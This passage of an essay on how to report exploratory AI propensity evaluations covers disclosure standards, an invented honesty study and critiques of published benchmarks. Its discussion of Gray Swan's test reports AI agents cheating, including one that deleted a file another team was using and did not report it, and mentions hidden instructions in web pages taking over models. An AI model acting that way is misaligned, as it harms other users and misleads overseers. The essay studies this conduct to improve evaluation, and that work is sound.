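Most of the other questions also suit a profile. They cover the exact model version, the number of items, an example item with a response, the number of runs, the uncertainty, the results under alternative conditions, whether anyone compared the automatic scorer with human graders, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. A few questions make sense only for a company, such as how long it allowed for interpreting the results before releasing the model. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending the standard to areas such as cybersecurity would be fairly easy. Adapting it to propensities would require replacing the questions about dangerous capabilities and adding one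 about how many prompts and models the team tried, which STREAM does not cover directly.

Two related proposals appeared in 2025. Audit Cards, from Staufer and colleagues, record the context of an evaluation, such as limits on computing power or access to data, and whether anyone reviewed the work independently. A checklist by Paskov, Byun and colleagues includes preregistering the analysis, but it is for rigorous tests of capability, and advice to preregister comes too late for researchers who have already collected their responses.

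Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to bring the scattered proposals together in *Evaluation Cards*. In a preregistered literature review, they kept 52 of 748 candidate papers and extracted 730 separate recommendations for evaluating AI. They used the review to build a framework that covers an evaluation from design to publication, with entries for preregistration, pilot runs and changes made during the test.

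They then built a public website that shows this information for thousands of models, but it leaves out most of the planning. The software collects what evaluators have already published, because the team believes people will not fill in another long form. Published results rarely include decisions made before or during a test, such as a commitment to a protocol, so the team leaves those to linked systems such as preregistration registries. An exploratory study has no registration to link to, and the site cannot collect its pilot runs or discarded prompts. Reuel and colleagues do cite PREP-Eval, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations, which was under review in 2025.

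### How much do published results disclose?

Reuel and colleagues also used their website to audit public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They give the number of results as 101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the body of the paper, a difference of about 0.1%. (The two parts also disagree on whether they interviewed ten or twelve people.)

To repeat a test, a reader needs at least the temperature and the limit on answer length. For tests of agents, the reader also needs the plan for the run and the limits on it. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these basic fields. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers filled in none of the basic fields and outside evaluators filled in 16.6%.

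These figures cover only the results the team gathered from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, so a temperature reported only in a paper's appendix could count as missing. But a reader who sees the score on a leaderboard will not know the temperature either. Even a recorded temperature may not be the one used, since Parikh found that many services ignore the temperature requested. The collection also overrepresents English-language tests and leading models.

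Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, so readers had nothing to compare it with. When more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same pair, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation. Suppose two teams each send model A the same 100 dilemmas once, in the same wording. The variance within a dilemma was about 0.084, so the standard error of each team's honesty rate is √(0.084/100), or 2.9 points, and the standard error of the difference between the teams is about 4.1 points. Their results would be more than five points apart roughly a fifth of the time, even if neither team had made a mistake. Half of all cases is still much more than a fifth, and differences in prompts and settings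 probably explain many of them, but few of the reports include the settings needed to check this.

The audit also reports that the database's field for a preregistration link was empty for every benchmark. This is weak evidence about how often people preregister, because the software may have had no source to fill it from.

### Conferences and journals

Researchers who submit a profile to a machine-learning conference usually have to complete a checklist. The best known is from NeurIPS, one of the largest. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. The 2025 version covers limitations, code and data, experimental settings and error bars, among other things, but has no question about whether the authors planned their analysis.

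It does include a question about computing resources, with instructions to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed experiments. This is meant to show how much computing the research took. For a profile, it would also give a rough idea of how much the team tried and left out.

Psychology has more experience than machine learning with questions about planning. A machine-learning conference could copy the lowest level of the Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines and have authors state whether they registered the study. However, many profiles appear as preprints, company reports or blog posts, which don't need an editor's approval, so a rule at conferences and journals would not cover them.

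### Would the standards tell two teams apart?

The table compares the documents on the two points that matter most for an exploratory profile.

| Document | Status | Covers propensity tests? | What it asks about how the team reached its analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Mainly for capabilities, with some use for other behaviour | Define the objective first and record the test settings |
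| International Network's guide | Voluntary | No | Record each change to the test and its effect |
| ISED's guide | Voluntary | Yes, in general terms | Explain why the measures and methods suit the purpose |
| EU Code of Practice | Binding only on companies that sign | Yes | Show that the result does not come from a flaw in the method |
| STREAM | Research proposal | No, only chemical and biological capabilities | Give falsification conditions and say whether the team preregistered them |
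| Paskov and colleagues' checklist | Research proposal | No, only capabilities | Preregister the analysis |
| Evaluation Cards | Working website | Yes, if the result is public | Link to a registration, if there is one |
| NeurIPS checklist | Compulsory for authors | Yes | Say whether the project used more computing than the paper reports |

Saying only that a study was not preregistered leaves out whether the team followed a private plan or kept searching until it found a pattern.

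Both studies could report exact model versions, temperatures, length limits, error bars, a comparison of the judge model with human readers, and declarations of interest. The answer to STREAM's question about preregistration would be "no" for both. The completed forms would make the two studies look equally careful.

Two entries in the table would reveal a difference between the teams. The network's record of each iteration would show the searchers' nine discarded wordings. The NeurIPS question would show that they used much more computing than they reported. If they ran all eleven wordings on all nine models, they collected 99 sets of responses and published 12, about an eighth of the total. But the network's guide excludes propensity evaluations, and the NeurIPS question applies only to conference papers and covers computing rather than the choices readers need to know about. It would miss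 the searchers' two discarded scoring rules almost completely, because rescoring saved responses takes very little computing.

No document in the table directly calls for two further facts: when a team wrote a private plan, and what it had already seen when it settled on the analysis. These facts distinguish Liga and colleagues' dated list of decisions from a bare statement that a study was exploratory.

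### The case against another checklist

Reuel and colleagues give good reasons to hesitate before creating a new checklist for exploratory propensity studies. They argue that forms and checklists take a lot of effort, make teams enter the same information several times and leave it scattered where nobody can compare it. They add that people have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. In their view, the field has a coordination problem that another standalone standard would not solve.

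ISED supports shared templates but warns that rigid standards can encourage gaming or limit innovation. Researchers who search through many prompts could game a template without lying, because a form with no question about discarded prompts lets them leave those prompts out. The completed form may even reassure readers who would otherwise have been suspicious.

McCaslin and colleagues respond to the point about effort by arguing that a common standard could make reporting faster and reduce mistakes, and they provide a three-page template. Companies often prepare their reports under severe time pressure, with several internal teams and outside evaluators contributing, and a shared standard would spare them from working out what to include each time. The two arguments are compatible, since one familiar form may save time even if having a dozen competing forms wastes it. Reuel and colleagues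 list fifteen earlier documentation formats and tools in their comparison, which suggests that the field is closer to having many competing forms.

Their own answer is to automate the work and make omissions visible. The website gives no pass marks and does not rank anyone by completeness. When a setting is missing, general readers see a plain sentence saying that nobody documented how the model was prompted. The same could work for planning, with a line such as "The evaluators have not said whether they chose this analysis before or after seeing the results". This is harder to game than a grade, although the site does calculate a completeness score, which someone could still raise by filling in the easy fields.

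Automatic collection reduces the burden of reporting by using only published material, so it misses discarded prompts, which is a serious limitation for exploratory studies. Teams that keep logs could count their prompts and models in minutes with a short script. The count would miss only prompts that a researcher tried in an ordinary chat window.

ISED allows evaluators to withhold test items that are sensitive or that later models would learn if they were published, and suggests describing how the items were made and checked instead. For dangerous material, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the details to an independent third party, whose statement then appears in the report. Neither reason justifies hiding the number of prompts tried, because a sentence like "We tried eleven wordings and report two" doesn't reveal the wordings.

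Box-ticking is mostly a problem with questions that have an obviously good answer. Asked "Is your analysis robust?", almost any team will say yes. A request for a number is harder to satisfy without thinking, and so is a question to which "no" is a respectable reply, such as STREAM's on preregistration. I therefore think the better course is to turn the main points of a full label into questions of this kind and add them to the forms that researchers already complete:

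- How many prompts, models and scoring rules did you try, and how many do you report?
- When did you settle on each main comparison, and which results had you seen by then?
- Did you write a plan, and can anyone outside the team confirm its date?

The planners could answer all three in a few lines. The searchers could too, if they had kept their logs, and their readers would learn how much they had searched before finding the pattern they published.

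## What does a complete report look like?

A complete report of the invented study needs a title, an abstract, a statement of how the researchers reached their results, the results, and a sentence about scope. Suppose the researchers dropped six of the 106 dilemmas they had written, tried three versions of the judge model's instructions, and wrote the second wording only after scoring the responses to the first.

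### The invented study, written up

The title could be:

*How often six language models chose honesty over a user's instruction: an exploratory study of 100 written dilemmas*

People often see only a report's title, in search results or reference lists, so it should include the behaviour the researchers counted, the size of the test and the word "exploratory".

The abstract needs only four sentences. The table sets it beside a misleading abstract drawn from the same data.

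| Complete abstract | What the sentence does | Misleading abstract |
|---|---|---|
| We gave six language models 100 written dilemmas in which a user's instruction conflicts with honesty, each in two wordings. | Defines the test | We measured the honesty of six language models across 12,000 responses. |
| We did not preregister the study, and we wrote the second wording after scoring the responses to the first. | Gives the order of events | As expected, the open model A was significantly more honest than the closed model B (62% against 55%, p = 0.02). |
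| Averaged over both wordings, the models chose honesty in 41% to 56.5% of their responses, but A and B changed places between wordings. | Puts the result next to its main weakness | This suggests that public scrutiny leads developers to train more truthful models. |
| The dilemmas were single messages to models without tools, so our results do not show how the models act as agents or why they differ. | Limits the claim | Companies that need honest AI should choose open models. |

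Every number in the misleading abstract is correct, but the abstract compares A and B only on the first wording and omits the second, in which B led by 6 points. "As expected" implies a prediction that nobody wrote down. The last two sentences generalise from one pair of models to all developers, and then give advice to companies.

The status statement comes next:

*We did not preregister this study and had no written plan. We wrote 106 dilemmas and dropped six before sending them to any model, because two readers disagreed about which response would be honest. We scored the responses to the first wording and then wrote the second. We tried three versions of the judge model's instructions and report the last. We tested no other models, and we chose every comparison after reading the responses.*

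A reader who suspects that the researchers wrote the second wording to remove A's lead can now look at the first wording alone. It also matters when the researchers dropped the six dilemmas. If they had done so after seeing that A was never honest in them, A's rate in the first wording would have risen from 58.5% to 62%.

The results for A and B follow:

*In the first wording, model A chose honesty in 62% of responses and model B in 55%, a difference of 7 points (interval −2 to 16). In the second, the figures were 51% and 57%, a difference of −6 points (interval −15 to 3). The intervals allow for all 30 comparisons between pairs of models, 15 in each wording.*

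These sentences show that the order changed and that neither gap is clearly different from zero. The sentences on open and closed models give all six scores and no average:

*Averaged over both wordings, the three open models chose honesty in 41%, 49% and 56.5% of responses, and the three closed models in 44%, 50% and 56%. Six models from three developers are too few to show whether open models in general are more or less honest.*

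The scope sentence ties the numbers to what the researchers tested:

*These rates describe six model versions, which we called between 2 and 9 June, in English dilemmas that we wrote ourselves and a judge model scored.*

Government testers already publish such notes. NIST warned that its benchmarks might cover different sets of models and different numbers of samples because it was reusing old records. It also warned that its transcript tool could miss cheating. UK AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. UK AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. In the invented study, the researchers should publish the scores under all three versions of the judge's instructions, since a change that makes the judge stricter lowers every model's honesty rate.

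### Three published profiles, read against the same points

*Default Identities* (2026) sorts models into types by the ethical vocabulary they use. Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench, described in The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, classifies models by moral theory. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat.

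| | Default Identities | Philosophy Bench | Gray Swan's cheating test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 17 models, five philosophical prompts, 2,550 responses | 100 dilemmas, models from four companies, three judge models | 20 models, 25 scenarios |
| Headline claim | Models fall into seven stable types | Claude follows duties and Grok follows outcomes | Cheating rates run from 0.8% to 62.8% |
| Planning | Calls itself descriptive; registration not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
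| Search | Not stated | Not stated | Publishes every result; discarded scenarios not stated |
| Uncertainty | Correlation between two judge models; no margins of error stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Settings | No system prompt or conversation history; temperature not stated | Effect of system prompts; other settings not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" here refers to the abstract of *Default Identities*, The Decoder's article and the tracker's short description of its test. Fuller documents may cover these points (Gray Swan has a separate methodology page), and a gap in a summary is not a sign of misconduct.

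The main strength of *Default Identities* is that readers can check much of it by counting words. For example, a word count is enough to confirm that xAI's Grok 4.1 never used "autonomy", "dignity" or "care" in 300 responses. Two judge models from different companies also scored every response on six dimensions, and their scores correlated at 0.69 to 0.86.

Some of the numbers need more explanation. The 2,550 responses from 17 models average 150 per model, but Grok 4.1 has 300, perhaps because the study included two versions of it. Only GPT-5.1 combined "flourishing", "autonomy" and "dignity", in 4.7% of its responses, which would be seven out of 150. A successor that did so 1% of the time would still have a 22% chance of never doing it in 150 responses, so the contrast between GPT-5.1 and its successor is weaker than it looks. The abstract describes its core findings as word counts, but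 one of them, similar refusals by four Chinese-developed models, comes with a "self-disclosure" figure that looks like a judge's rating.

The names of the types also go beyond description. "Alignment-Absorbed" suggests that a model got its vocabulary from its training, which a comparison of finished models cannot show. The strongest sentence the evidence supports is narrower:

*In 300 responses to five philosophical prompts, sent without a system prompt, Grok 4.1 never used the words "autonomy", "dignity" or "care".*

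Philosophy Bench uses realistic situations, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Three models decide by majority vote whether a response leans towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, or deontology, which judges them by duties. Brady also changed the system prompt to push models towards one theory or the other, and pushing them towards deontology had the larger effect. Because Brady changed the prompt directly, this result is better evidence of a cause than any comparison between companies' models.

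The claim in the headline row is harder to support. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would break a duty, but a model would also score low if it refused many requests of any kind, and one that obeyed everyone would look consequentialist. Grok 4.2 reportedly carried out requests with little reflection on their morality. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of models' safeguards, addresses a similar problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one, so that a model can't look good just by refusing.

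The choice of judges also needs attention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a model on the panel, and xAI has none. Brady could publish each judge's verdicts separately to show whether this matters. The article also omits how many requests the 24% covers. With 50 requests and one response to each, the margin would be about 12 points, and with 100 it would be about 8. A defensible summary would be:

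*In Philosophy Bench's scenarios, as three AI judges scored them, Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of the requests that would have broken a duty.*

Unlike the other two, Gray Swan promises to run each new release on the scenarios its researchers write and to publish every result. The researchers cannot have picked scenarios to suit the answers of a model released after the scenarios were final, so that model's results are close to a planned test even without preregistration.

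In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes more than tampering with a score. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Faisal reports 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. If every scenario had only one variant and no run failed, every model's rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate was 4.1%, so some scenarios probably had several variants.

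Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, which matters most when the rates are close. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from one scenario in which it cheated a fifth of the time. Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% could come almost entirely from one scenario in which it always cheated. At the other end, Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. If each of them always cheated in some scenarios and never in others, the margin for new scenarios would be about 20 points. The test clearly separates the top of the list from the bottom, but may not separate neighbours. It supports this sentence:

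*In Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on average and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, by Gray Swan's definition of cheating.*

The summaries of all three profiles leave out the search, though disclosing it can take a single sentence. Mahajan (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs*, gave three open models three kinds of safety dilemma and collected 90 responses. For each response and each of eleven ethical theories, the paper computes

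v = s + ωd,

where s is the response's similarity in meaning to standard statements of the theory, d is a count of words associated with it, and ω is the weight given to the words. Mahajan set ω to 0.4 after checking how consistent the resulting clusters were at different weights. Readers can therefore see that the three "recurring behavioral patterns" in the abstract depend partly on a setting chosen to make clusters consistent.

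The abstract doesn't mention the tuning. It presents a second analysis, without the word counts, as confirmation, but the two sets of clusters matched only moderately (0.475, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). A fuller report would show the clusters at every weight Mahajan tried.

### What the press kept

Gray Swan qualifies its test result by describing the rate as a share of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the tasks as "ordinary".

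| Article | What survived | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Faisal | 25 scenarios, 11 environments, five runs of each variant | The rate became a share of scenarios |
| TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* | 25 scenarios | "Ordinary" tasks became "complex" ones |
| Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten* | Ordinary tasks | The 25 scenarios became "all tasks" |
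| iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* | 25 scenarios | The headline adds that open models fared worst |
| Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* | 25 scenarios; results differ between types of test | Cheating became lying, and low scorers became "the most honest" |
| Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* | 25 scenarios; results depend on the risk tested | Little |

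Faisal's version cannot be right, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of a scenario. The mistake is easy to make because the average of many rates has no simple everyday name. Heute, for example, wrote that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 use unfair tricks in more than half of all tasks, which would include ordinary tasks such as drafting emails.

The iAfrica headline better fits another of Gray Swan's tests, which measured how often hidden instructions in a document or web page could take over a model. An open model from Nvidia did worst on that test, at 94.3%, but two closed models did worst on cheating. Readers would probably assume that the headline covered both tests.

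Albeu, an Albanian outlet, was the most careful. It put "in Gray Swan's tests" in its headline and noted that the figures on hidden instructions relate to the scenarios in that test.

Five of the six articles kept the number of scenarios, usually in the same sentence as a rate. This agrees with the advice to build a qualification into the claim, but the sample is small and the articles aren't independent. iAfrica based its article on reporting by TechCrunch, a technology news site, and Heute cited a German site that had cited TechCrunch. The articles couldn't have kept a margin of error, because the short description doesn't include one.

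### What to release and what to withhold

Readers can check the invented study only if they have the full text of every prompt, the 12,000 raw responses and the code that collected, scored and analysed them. For instance, a reader of *Default Identities* who wonders whether the count for "care" included "careful" can recount the words in the public responses.

Parikh released all of this for his census of one-word answers. He also dated each transcript and tagged each snapshot of the data, so others can return to the exact version behind a result. His design required 105 models × 96 prompts × 8 answers = 80,640 calls. He reports that he made 78,708 of them and got 78,348 valid answers. Most of the missing calls were to models that became unavailable before he added new prompts.

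He also reports variants that did not work out. In a pilot, he scored free-form answers by how far apart they were in meaning, and the model ernie-4.5 looked like the clearest outlier. When he read the answers, he found that the measure reflected the model's wordiness and formatting. Later he dropped the instruction to reply with one word. The most popular answers mostly stayed the same, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.58 with the original ones. A reader who knows this can trust the finding that models converge but be more careful about any one model's rank.

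In the invented study, the failed variants would be the six dropped dilemmas and the two earlier versions of the judge's instructions, with the scores they produced. The researchers could put these in one folder with a short note on why they abandoned each variant.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which Canada's guide accepts as one reason for withholding material. But outsiders then cannot judge whether the 25 scenarios resemble ordinary work. Researchers should also withhold dangerous prompts and any conversations that could identify real users.

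Scale AI published 500 of the more than 1,010 prompts in *Fortress* and uses a private set to guard against contamination. If a later model does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

Besides describing how they wrote the withheld items, researchers can publish a few examples and the result for each item under a code number. They can also publish a checksum, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone edits it. Zenodo, the online archive that hosts *Default Identities*, shows one for the paper. If Gray Swan published a checksum for its private scenarios, an auditor could later confirm that Gray Swan had tested every model on the same scenarios.

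### Turning an exploratory result into a test

Suppose the researchers want to know whether model D really is less honest than model B. Averaged over both wordings, D chose honesty in 44% of its responses and B in 56%. The researchers noticed this gap in the data, so they need new data to test it, and they should register the test before they collect any:

*Hypothesis: on 200 new dilemmas, model D will choose honesty less often than model B, averaged over both wordings. We will call the hypothesis supported if the 95% interval for the difference (D minus B) lies entirely below zero. We will publish the result either way. We had seen 12,000 responses to 100 earlier dilemmas when we wrote this.*

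The number of dilemmas follows from the size of the gap they want to be able to detect. If the difference between D and B varies from dilemma to dilemma as much as the one between A and B did, with a standard deviation of 30 points, then for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of g points they need about

n = (2.8 × 30 / g)²

dilemmas. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% interval, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. A gap of 12 points needs only 49 dilemmas. But a gap that caught the researchers' attention is probably larger than the real one. If the real gap is 6 points, 49 dilemmas would detect it only about 29% of the time, and they would need 196. Planning for half the observed gap is a simple precaution.

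Someone who doesn't know which of the old dilemmas separated D from B should write the new ones, because anyone who knows may unintentionally write more of the same kind. The writer should follow the same written rules as before. If the dilemmas need a trial run, the researchers can use model C, so that nobody sees how B or D answers before the real test. The registration should also include the wordings, the judge's instructions, the rules for handling unclear responses and the code.

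They also have to decide which versions of the models to test. Testing the same versions on new dilemmas shows whether the gap was a chance result of the first 100 dilemmas. Testing later versions shows whether the gap is typical of the two developers' models, which matters more to a company that will use next year's releases. The researchers should register these as separate hypotheses and test both.

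Sometimes another organisation will test a prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test. Anyone who expects that lead to last could register a prediction now, for example that the next model from each company will cheat in fewer than 5% of runs. Gray Swan has promised to test each new release and publish the result, so the person making the prediction could not adjust the test to fit it.

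The researchers in the invented study should add the outcome to the first report, whatever it is, as well as publishing it separately. Many people will find only the first report, and they need to know if the gap between B and D has disappeared.
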